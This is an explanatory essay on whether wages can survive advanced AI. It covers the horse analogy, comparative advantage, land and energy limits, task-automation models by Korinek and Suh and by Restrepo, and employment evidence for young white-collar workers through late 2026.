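Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in education, care, hospitality, therapy and similar local services, roughly three in ten workers. To employ everyone, these sectors would have to more than triple in size while machines took over the tasks that customers don't mind having automated. People may pay for a nurse's presence, for example, but hardly anyone would pay extra to have a person complete her records.

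Even a small labour share can support good wages if output per worker grows enough. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of the economy, and wages in those industries make up less than 0.6 percent. If those wages were the only labour income, output per worker would have to rise about a hundredfold for average pay to match today's, which is based on a labour share of 60 percent. If relational work of every kind received 15 percent of income, a fourfold rise would be enough. But even with that average, a few entertainers could be rich while a great many carers were poorly paid.

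Pay also depends on who owns the machines. Workers can buy each other's services, but the money they spend on machine-made goods goes to the owners and returns as wages only if the owners buy human work. If one household in a hundred owned nearly everything and had to employ all the others, each would need staff from 99 households. Even owners who love company and status would have limited time to use so many people's services. Widely shared ownership would help because millions of families would then want teachers and childminders and be able to afford them.

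Imas limits his argument to rich economies. A country that depends on exporting shirts or phones could lose those sales to automated factories abroad, and its people might be too poor to replace the lost jobs by paying for one another's services.

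## The comparison with horses and the argument from comparative advantage

If customers spend too little on human work, people could end up like working horses, which machines replaced in about forty years. Wassily Leontief, an American economist who won the 1973 Nobel prize for studying what industries buy from one another, made this comparison famous.

### Leontief's horses

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Leontief argued that a drastic wage cut would only temporarily delay the replacement of workers by machines, because the machines would keep improving. He compared workers to horses in a 1983 article, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), pointing out that a farmer could not have put off buying a tractor by giving his horses fewer oats.

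He also noticed that productivity statistics can hide the change. Suppose a farm replaces nine of its ten horses with tractors and harvests as much as before. The harvest per horse rises tenfold, although the remaining horse does no more work than it used to and is worth less to the farmer.

The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the peak on farms at 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918, and fewer than 3 million remained by 1960. The number off farms fell faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

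Earlier inventions had been good for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, and that cheap transport created more cargo. Railways nearly wiped out the coaches between Liverpool and Manchester, but horses were still needed to take passengers and goods to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1900, anyone judging by experience would have expected horses to adapt to engines too.

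Leontief was wrong about the timing for people. In 1982, when American unemployment was above 10 percent, he saw a chronic upward trend in the rate, but Conversable Economist notes that it has since fallen to 5.5 percent or lower several times. This does not refute his comparison of workers with horses, because horses also did well for decades after the steam engine.

### How people differ from horses

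Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, object that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Leontief himself had made the point about voting in 1979.

He also described a prosperous family farm in Iowa that had mechanised over fifty years, where the family now worked much shorter hours. Its labour may have earned no more than before, but the family lived far better because it owned the machines. Conversable Economist objects that about nine in ten of the family's neighbours left farming over the same period. Ownership protects people only if they own enough, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite estimates that the poorer half of a population generally holds about 5 percent of the wealth.

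Voters can tax the owners of machines or restrict what the machines do. Taxes and transfers can support people whose work has lost its value, but they do not make the work valuable again. They also depend on elections that can change policy, which many countries do not have.

People can learn new tasks and use better tools, which could keep wages up without help from the government. Horses also moved into new tasks, but as Tabarrok (2025), in *What about the horses?*, points out, a horse cannot drive a tractor. The difficulty is that investors choose between equipping workers and buying machines that need no workers. In the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches a model of this choice. With a standard value for labour's weight in production, it gives:

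Wage growth = 1.5 × growth in technology that helps workers − 0.5 × growth in technology that replaces them

Wages hold steady only if the technology that helps workers improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 2 percent a year and the second by 10 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year, because investors move their money from workers' equipment to robots.

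Finally, people are customers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that unlimited wants do not guarantee jobs, since demand for transport grew enormously while demand for horses collapsed. Economic Forces argues that demand for human labour could disappear completely only if no dollar anyone spent paid for a person's work at any stage of production. Suppose AI does all the work behind 85 percent of spending, and human labour makes up 30 percent of the cost of everything else. Workers would still receive 4.5 percent of income:

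0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

But complete disappearance is too strict a test, because farms still had a few million horses in 1960. If labour received only 4.5 percent of income, output per worker would have to be about thirteen times today's for average pay to stay at its present level. People without wages would also need some other income to remain customers.

### Comparative advantage

The argument from comparative advantage seems to guarantee that people will have work however good machines become. The opportunity cost of making something is whatever the producer could have made instead. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if their opportunity cost of making it is lower than that of others, even if the others are better at making everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of an investor who types faster than his secretary. He still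 hires the secretary, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from making deals.

Suppose a server can produce 100 reports or 20 lessons in an hour, while a person can produce one report or one lesson. The server gives up five reports for each lesson it produces, while the person gives up only one, so she should teach. Nobody will give her more than five reports for a lesson, since the server can provide one in the time it takes to write five reports. She won't accept less than one, since she could write a report herself in that hour.

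The table shows how her highest possible pay changes as the server improves.

| Reports per server-hour | Lessons per server-hour | Server's cost per lesson | Most the person can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 reports | 5 reports |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 reports | 5 reports |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 report | 1 report |
| 100,000 | 200 | 500 reports | 500 reports |

If the server becomes a hundred times better at both tasks, the ceiling on her pay stays at five reports. The ceiling falls if the server improves more at lessons and rises if it improves more at reports, so she gains most from AI that gets better at work she does not do.

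The argument shows that she will not lose by trading with the server's owner, but not that she will earn a living wage. Suppose she teaches eight hours a day and her food and housing cost 16 reports a day. She can earn up to 40 reports a day in the first row of the table but only 8 in the third. She has work in both cases, but in the third row her pay does not cover her food and housing.

Joel Mokyr and two other economic historians wrote in 2015 that comparative advantage "strongly suggests" most workers will still have useful tasks. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* responds with an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day or carry five tons for a mile, while a tractor can plough five acres or carry fifty tons for a mile. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to carry ten more tons for a mile, but if that earns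 less than the horse costs to feed, the farmer is better off without the horse. The same happened in England, which had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, according to a historical account quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. They could always have all kept working at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that compute will always be limited, so using it for one task will always mean giving up another. If some amount of compute can do $2,000 worth of engineering or $1,000 worth of medicine, it should do the engineering and leave the medicine to a human doctor, even if the doctor produces only $200 worth in the same time. He adds that more AI cannot undermine this argument, because a richer society will have ever more valuable uses for compute, but he does not claim that good jobs are certain.

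A richer society spends more on compute in total, but it also has more compute, so each unit doesn't necessarily become more valuable. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit levels off. If better software then cuts the compute needed for a lesson to a tenth, the most a teacher can earn also falls.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar limit in a model of firms that employ both people and AI. A worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine. People can earn more than that if they are good enough at coordinating others. In one simulation, such coordinators keep their jobs as AI improves while other workers lose theirs, but wages fall for both groups.

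### When one trading partner is very large

Servers may do most of the teaching as well as all the report writing. Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 servers each work for an hour, and customers want one lesson with every report. If the servers only wrote reports and the people only taught, they would produce 100,000 reports and 1,000 lessons, and customers would have no use for 99,000 of the reports. It is better for the servers to spend 825 of their 1,000 hours teaching, which yields 17,500 reports and 17,500 lessons, with people giving only 1,000 of the lessons.

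Restrepo makes this point about AGI. Comparative advantage, which Ricardo used to explain trade between countries, does not require both sides to specialise fully. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. In this example, a lesson trades for five reports because the servers give up five reports for each lesson they produce. People already earn the most they can, so adding servers cannot raise their pay. With a million servers, people would still earn five reports an hour, but their share of total income would fall from 4.8 percent to about 0.005 percent.

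### Land, energy and the cost of living

In these examples a person can always earn at least one report an hour, because writing one takes only time. In reality people also need food, housing and energy, and AI competes with them for land and energy. Smith accepts that this is the weak point in his argument, since the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food.

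Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, turns this into a general objection. Subsistence is the minimum a person needs to stay alive. Barnett adds land, *W*, to a standard production function and counts AI workers as part of labour, *L*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup> × *W*<sup>*c*</sup>

The exponents add up to one, so doubling labour and capital doubles output only if land doubles too. Suppose labour receives 60 percent of income, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, wages halve and rent per acre rises about 500 times, so an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Technology that doubles output from the same inputs would restore the wage, but it would also double the rent. People would then have as many goods in general as before, but they could afford food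 only if farmers learned to grow far more of it on each acre.

In a world without AI, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. Barnett argues that AI removes this floor, because AI workers could keep working at wages on which people would starve.

He expects innovation to keep wages up for a while, possibly for many years after AGI, but not forever. Even 1 percent annual productivity growth for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10<sup>129</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

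Those odds are much less certain than the logic. Limits thousands of years away don't justify expecting a collapse by 2045, so the one-in-three estimate must rest mainly on Barnett's other argument, that AI workers could multiply faster than the factories and railways they need. One host of the podcast Empiricrafting gives odds of about 70 percent that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

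The history of horses supports only part of Barnett's objection. Horse feed became cheaper as engines replaced horses. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, and the land used to feed American horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Farmers still gave up their horses, probably because stables and the farmers' own time cost too much for what the horses could do. If machines competed with people for land, people would face a further problem that horses never had.

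Tabarrok, replying to Barnett, denies that AI workers are simply more labour. An AI might do the work of a thousand software engineers but of only two economists, so people and AI would specialise, and each person would produce more. Tabarrok concedes that the goods people make could still lose value faster than their output grew. He thinks horses did badly because engines were about equally superior at everything horses did. Yet Olmstead and Rhode describe how early tractors could plough, but could not work between rows of growing crops until a new design arrived in 1924. In 1940, more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Horses kept some advantages for decades, but these only delayed their replacement.

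Smith has two other replies. Chip factories become more expensive with each generation, so the difficulty of making chips may limit AI before energy does. Governments could also tax the owners of AI or limit the resources it uses. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he called for limits on data centres. Such limits could keep food affordable, but people would then depend on governments to maintain them.

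Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to raise living standards even if wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. A family that owns farmland could grow its own food or live on the rent, however little its labour was worth, but one that rents its home and lives on wages would have to compete with data centres for land.

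## What happens to wages if machines can do every task

Capable machines could reduce wages even without a shortage of land or energy. People earn much of their pay because their labour is scarce, and machines that could do everything would end that scarcity. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, conclude that wages would collapse, possibly some time before machines could do everything. Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Both can be right because they compare wages with different starting points.

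### Tasks in order of complexity

Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the amount of compute a machine needs to do them. Adding numbers ranks near the bottom and walking over uneven ground much higher, in line with Moravec's paradox. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computing improves.

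New jobs are made up of the same small tasks as old ones. A prompt engineer, whose job is to write instructions for AI systems, decides what she wants, writes a request, reads the answer and decides whether to try again. People did all of these things before AI systems existed. If this is right, new kinds of work offer no lasting protection from automation, since machines that could do all the small tasks could do any job made up of them.

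In the model, tasks are complements, and one unit of capital does as much as one worker at any task that machines can do. The table applies the model's formula to its starting values: 4.6 units of capital per worker, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, and machines that can do 61 percent of tasks. The 61 percent comes from matching a labour share of 66 percent, not from a count of tasks. The table holds the amount of capital fixed and sets the starting point to 100.

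| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 36 |
| 61% (starting point) | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines do more of the tasks that complement human work, but later lowers them, because workers crowd into fewer tasks. When machines can do 82 percent of tasks, each task gets the same amount of work whether people or machines do it. Beyond that point, the tasks only people can do no longer keep everyone busy, so some people have to do tasks that machines can also do. Nobody will pay those workers more than a machine would cost, and competition brings everyone else's pay down to the same level.

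Wages therefore reach their floor while machines still cannot do nearly a fifth of tasks. Tasks that only people can do keep wages high only if they require enough workers. In another illustration, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are much harder to substitute, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent.

### The race between automation and capital

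The table is too pessimistic in one respect. Automation raises the return on capital, so people save more and build more machines, which makes workers scarcer again. Labour keeps its scarcity as long as:

Capital per worker > share of tasks machines can do / share they cannot do

When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, keeping wages above the floor takes more than 9 units of capital per worker. At 99 percent it takes more than 99 units, and at 99.9 percent more than 999. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, machines will eventually be able to do all of them, and wages will then fall to the floor however much people save. Such a limit is plausible, since a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation.

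If there is no upper limit, machines never finish. Suppose they take over a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks each year. The capital needed to keep labour scarce then grows by about the same percentage, so the outcome depends on whether actual capital grows faster. With Korinek and Suh's values, the long-run growth rate of capital in a highly automated economy is 18 percent a year:

(0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18

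Here a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, and a tenth of the capital wears out in that time. The other two numbers measure how strongly people prefer consuming now to saving.

| Remaining tasks machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages fall to the floor |

Up to 9 percent, faster automation is better for workers, because the economy can put its plentiful capital to use in more tasks. Beyond that, capital struggles to keep up. At 15 percent, wages grow by 6 percent a year but output grows by 18, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (The paper states that the share approaches one in this range, but its own growth rates contradict that.)

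The thresholds of 9 and 18 percent depend on the assumed return on capital, so the general pattern is more reliable than the figures. The model also leaves out improvements in how well machines do the tasks they have already taken over, which Jones and Tonetti consider the main source of past productivity growth. These improvements would help workers in the same way as extra capital, but they could not keep labour scarce once machines did every task.

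### Four simulations

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, estimated that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek and Suh simulated both ends of that range, and two scenarios in which some tasks always remain for people.

| Scenario | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year, without end | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages almost keep pace |
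| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20, while output growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then a long tail of difficult ones | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

At 18 percent growth a year, the economy would take about two years to add the 32 percent of extra output in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030. Yet in both AGI scenarios, none of this growth goes to wages, which stay at the floor. In the burst scenario, wages recover because automation slows down and capital has time to catch up.

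At the floor, wages are 64 percent lower than at the start, but this figure is poorly supported. It assumes that one unit of capital replaces one worker, so the equipment an average worker now uses would be enough to replace 4.6 people. If a machine that could do everything a person does cost far more than one unit of capital, its rental price and the wage floor would both be higher, and the floor could even be above today's wage. Nobody knows what such a machine would cost. The better-supported conclusion is that, without further improvements in technology, wages would stop growing with output.

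If the model's economy also needs a mineral in fixed supply, which accounts for 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the machines' level after 25. This happens even under business as usual, because the mineral limits how much capital is worth building. Automating research instead raises wages, because better technology increases the output of everything, including workers whose wages have fallen to the machines' level. In the simulation, output and wages approach infinity shortly after year 10. Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to stop such an explosion eventually, but they don't model the two effects together.

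Governments could also reserve some tasks for people. The model's examples of these "nostalgic jobs" are priests, judges and lawmakers. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would leave automation alone until year 14 and then slow it down. Wages would keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have. Limits on automation might also be hard to defend if, for instance, AI judges proved much fairer than human ones.

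These simulations treat all workers as alike. When workers differ in the most complex task they can do, machines overtake them one after another. A shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while everyone else's wages fall to the floor.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, focuses more on where the economy ends up than on how it gets there. He assumes that AGI arrives, so that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of compute, and that total compute grows without limit.

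He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. If its quantity stayed fixed while the rest of the economy grew, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity without becoming ever more expensive. His examples include hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

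With enough compute, AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because any kind left entirely to people would eventually become so valuable that firms would put compute into it. Supplementary work may remain entirely human, because the compute has better uses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as a prediction about most jobs, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility".

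The premise that compute can replace every kind of work extends to work that depends on human contact. Restrepo argues that a tireless AI therapist with unlimited attention could make up for not being human. In *Discussion*, their published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that the same is true of athletes, because fans value the human struggle itself. They add that the conclusions about growth hardly depend on AI replacing every kind of work, since output can grow without limit if AI does enough of them.

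In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for the paper, Restrepo answers that human sport and art would have to compete with entertainment made by AI. Their value also depends on culture. The American football star Tom Brady, for example, would have been poor in Colombia. Even if everyone valued some human art infinitely, only a few people would earn growing pay from it. This reply is convincing for stars but less so for work such as childcare, which needs many people.

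### When output becomes a sum

Before AGI, people and compute make each other more productive. For example, if output is the square root of the product of compute and labour, 99 times as much compute raises wages about tenfold, even though the workers are no more skilled. After AGI, more compute no longer makes workers more productive. A worker who does something that would otherwise take 10 units of compute frees those units for another use, so she is worth as much as 10 more units of compute.

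The economy then has a single pool of resources, and with constant returns to scale, output is proportional to it. With *Q* for the amount of compute, *L* for the number of workers, *C* for the compute each worker replaces and *A* for the output of one unit of compute:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C* × *L*)

Supplementary work that only people do adds a separate, limited amount. Suppose 100 workers each replace 10 units of compute, and each unit produces $5,000 of output a year.

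| Compute | Compute the workers replace | Output | Pay per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 1,000 units | 10 million dollars | 50,000 dollars | 50% |
| 99,000 units | 1,000 units | 500 million dollars | 50,000 dollars | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold while pay per worker stays the same, and all the extra income goes to the owners of compute. Supplementary work cannot restore wage growth, because its pay cannot rise above the cost of the compute that could do the same work.

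How soon labour's share becomes small depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for one human brain and a 2023 figure of about 10<sup>21</sup> for all the world's computers. With 8 billion people, computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match all human brains. Lichtenberg gives 10<sup>18</sup> for all human brains combined, which would mean that computers had already overtaken humanity. In the very long run, computing capacity might reach 10<sup>54</sup> operations per second, and people would then be a negligible part of the total. These comparisons are very rough, because AI may need more or less compute than a brain for the same work.

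Wages stay flat in this example because *A* is constant. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does research and raises the productivity of everything. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and new ideas become harder to find at a rate that holds technical progress to half that rate, technology improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 30 percent. According to his formula, wages grow by 10 percent a year along with technology, even as labour's share shrinks towards zero. His model does not produce the explosion in Korinek and Suh's version because he takes the growth of compute as given. In their model, a richer economy can build capital faster.

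### A zone without AI

Restrepo finds that total wages after AGI cannot be lower than before it. Suppose people earned an average of 40,000 dollars a year before AGI and would earn only 30,000 after it. A small group with the same mix of skills as everyone else could move to a zone without AI and work as people used to. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 40,000 dollars each. The rest of the economy would lose only 30,000 dollars for each person who left, because pay equals marginal product, so total output would rise by 10,000 dollars for each person who moved.

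But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so no such gain can exist, and the average wage cannot have fallen to 30,000. The argument works even if nobody moves, but it applies only to total pay, not to pay in each occupation.

The argument fails if the zone needs something scarce that the AI economy also uses. Suppose each worker needs a plot of land, and that before AGI the 40,000 dollars were split into 36,000 in wages and 4,000 in rent. If data centres would now pay 25,000 dollars for the plot, a worker in the zone has only 15,000 left after rent. Wages could therefore fall by more than half, which is the danger Barnett describes.

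Restrepo acknowledges the problem but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents combined still could not fall. In the example, the two add up to 40,000 dollars as before, though a tenant would receive only the wages.

The economists Benzell and Fradkin are harsher about Restrepo's paper in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Fradkin calls the argument "ridiculous". Benzell compares it to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest and make a knife, and points out that a powerful AI might need the wood first. He also thinks investors could stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because AI would offer a better return. Restrepo's model excludes this possibility because compute is the only thing in it that anyone can accumulate.

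### Why wages can both collapse and end higher

The guarantee compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all. Korinek and Suh's wage collapse starts from something like the present, when machines already do many tasks and people are scarce in the others. In their numbers, the wage is 36 when machines can do nothing, 100 at the starting point and 36 again when machines can do everything. The wage falls 64 percent from the starting point, but only to its level without machines, so the guarantee just holds.

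A zone that used present technology would not save today's wages either. Before automation, each worker produces 2.14 units of output with 4.6 units of capital. After full automation, that capital would earn 2.3 units without any workers, so a zone that had to rent it would pay more in rent than it produced, leaving nothing for wages. People who owned their equipment could keep their income, but it would come from their capital rather than their labour.

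Thompson and colleagues make the same objection to Restrepo's conclusion. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation, and cite Autor and Thompson's findings on expertise. They also question whether pay would still follow marginal products if the owners of AGI companies gained overwhelming political power. The guarantee does not cover the comparison with today, which matters more to people working now.

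### Gradual and abrupt transitions

The path to full automation also depends on whether expensive compute or a missing algorithm holds AI back. Suppose a court interpreter earns 100,000 dollars a year for the tasks machines have not yet taken over. If AI could do those tasks but cost 150,000 dollars a year to run, the court would keep paying her salary until cheaper compute brought the AI's cost down to that level. Her pay would then fall gradually with the AI's cost. If compute were already cheap and only the algorithm were missing, the court could switch as soon as somebody invented it, and her pay might fall at once to the cost of running the AI, say 30,000 dollars.

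Restrepo shows that when compute is the constraint on automation, total wages rise throughout the transition, although pay in some occupations falls for a time. If algorithms are held fixed, adding compute makes each unit of it cheaper, which benefits workers as a group. When algorithms are the constraint, total wages can suddenly fall as well as rise. People whose work AI can't yet do earn large premiums until AI can do it.

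Lichtenberg sees a resemblance in the pay of American construction workers, who earn about 32 percent more on data centres than on other sites. But the building boom probably explains more of that premium than automation in other occupations does.

Korinek and Suh examine a mixture of the two cases, in which AI suddenly becomes able to do a batch of tasks but the compute for them still has to be built. Wages fall while the new compute replaces people in those tasks. Once it has replaced them all, more compute makes the tasks cheaper and raises wages in the remaining work.

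Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and algorithms to limit the automation of others. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as easily as Restrepo assumes. The price of a given amount of processor performance fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. They cite an estimate that employing people for computer vision tasks AI can already do would remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

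This evidence has limits. The price figures are old and cover ordinary processors, while chips for AI kept improving for longer. Li and colleagues found that many more vision tasks are worth automating when firms share the cost of one system. Algorithms have also improved much faster than chips. Thompson and colleagues also report an estimate that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as 22,000 times more computing power would have, compared with 45 times for more efficient hardware. If algorithms keep improving at that rate, a shortage of compute may not delay automation for long, and workers would have less of the protection that a gradual transition gives.

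## What the evidence to late 2026 shows about AI and employment

Of AI's possible effects on employment, the evidence to late 2026 best supports slower hiring of young people in some white-collar occupations, but economists disagree about how much of it AI caused. When employers keep their staff but fill fewer vacancies, they mostly hurt people looking for a first job. If employers had replaced workers with AI on a large scale since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, layoffs would have risen and employment would have fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most work. If AI had mainly made workers more productive, employment or pay in those occupations would have held up or grown. The effects might also still be too small to measure.

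### The national figures

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the country lost 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). A rate that low rules out mass unemployment so far. It could still miss a smaller change, because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work and because new jobs elsewhere can offset losses in the occupations most exposed to AI. The labour share is at a record low, but this has several possible causes besides AI.

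The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and its partner RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause, but its estimate cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes. The decline also began only months after ChatGPT came out, so the early part probably had other causes, such as higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic.

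Companies attribute few of their layoffs to AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count may be too high, because chief executives would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit they hired too many people, as an analysis from Brookings, an American think tank, points out. It may also be too low, because it leaves out vacancies that companies never filled and layoffs for which they gave other reasons. Goldman also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, though many of those jobs will end with the building boom.

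Workers report more losses than companies do. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of all American workers would be nearly 5 million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. However, 3 percent of this sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers often don't know why they lost a job.

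### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of slower hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over.

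Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and in the most exposed group it still grew by about 4 percent. The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

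Hiring has slowed more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Dismissals do not explain the gap in young people's employment, because since 2022 young people in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed.

The gap also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of use in occupations where users mostly hand over tasks. It did not fall similarly where users mostly work with the AI, and employment of people over 40 rose slightly in those occupations. This fits the distinction between automation and augmentation, although the usage data cover only one AI company's customers.

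### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022. Brookings cites research by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations started falling that year, before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, also tend to have little exposure to AI. Higher rates could explain why the decline began, but they don't explain well why it continued into 2026.

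The pandemic could explain part of the relative decline in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. By mid-2020, their employment in those occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, which leaves about 17 points to be explained by AI or something else.

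The result weakens most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. The difference in young people's employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI then shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and is only marginally significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates in general. But AI is especially good at applying the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect.

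The gap is also much smaller in a national survey by the US Census Bureau, at about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health care and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Some young people may have found work with employers outside the ADP sample, which contains mostly larger firms. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

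The slowdown in hiring for exposed white-collar jobs is therefore well supported. The 19 percent figure applies to the ADP firms and probably overstates the gap in the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present it as an estimate of AI's effect.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

If AI caused the slowdown, it should be larger at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. They compared how these changed for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and for those that had not. A rise in interest rates would affect both groups, so it should not distort the comparison much.

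Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, including for heavy users and early-career workers. Workers did change tasks and occupations more often when they or their employers adopted AI.

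Danish records show a decline in early-career employment like the American one. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) notes that Humlum and Vestergaard did not find a strong link between the decline and firms' use of AI. This is the best evidence that something else caused much of the decline, at least in Denmark.

The comparison could miss some effects of AI. Suppose a translation agency uses AI to halve its prices and takes customers from an agency that doesn't use it. The second agency may stop hiring because of AI, but the study would count it as unaffected. A firm may also leave vacancies unfilled because it expects AI to do the work soon. The Danish records end in 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now.

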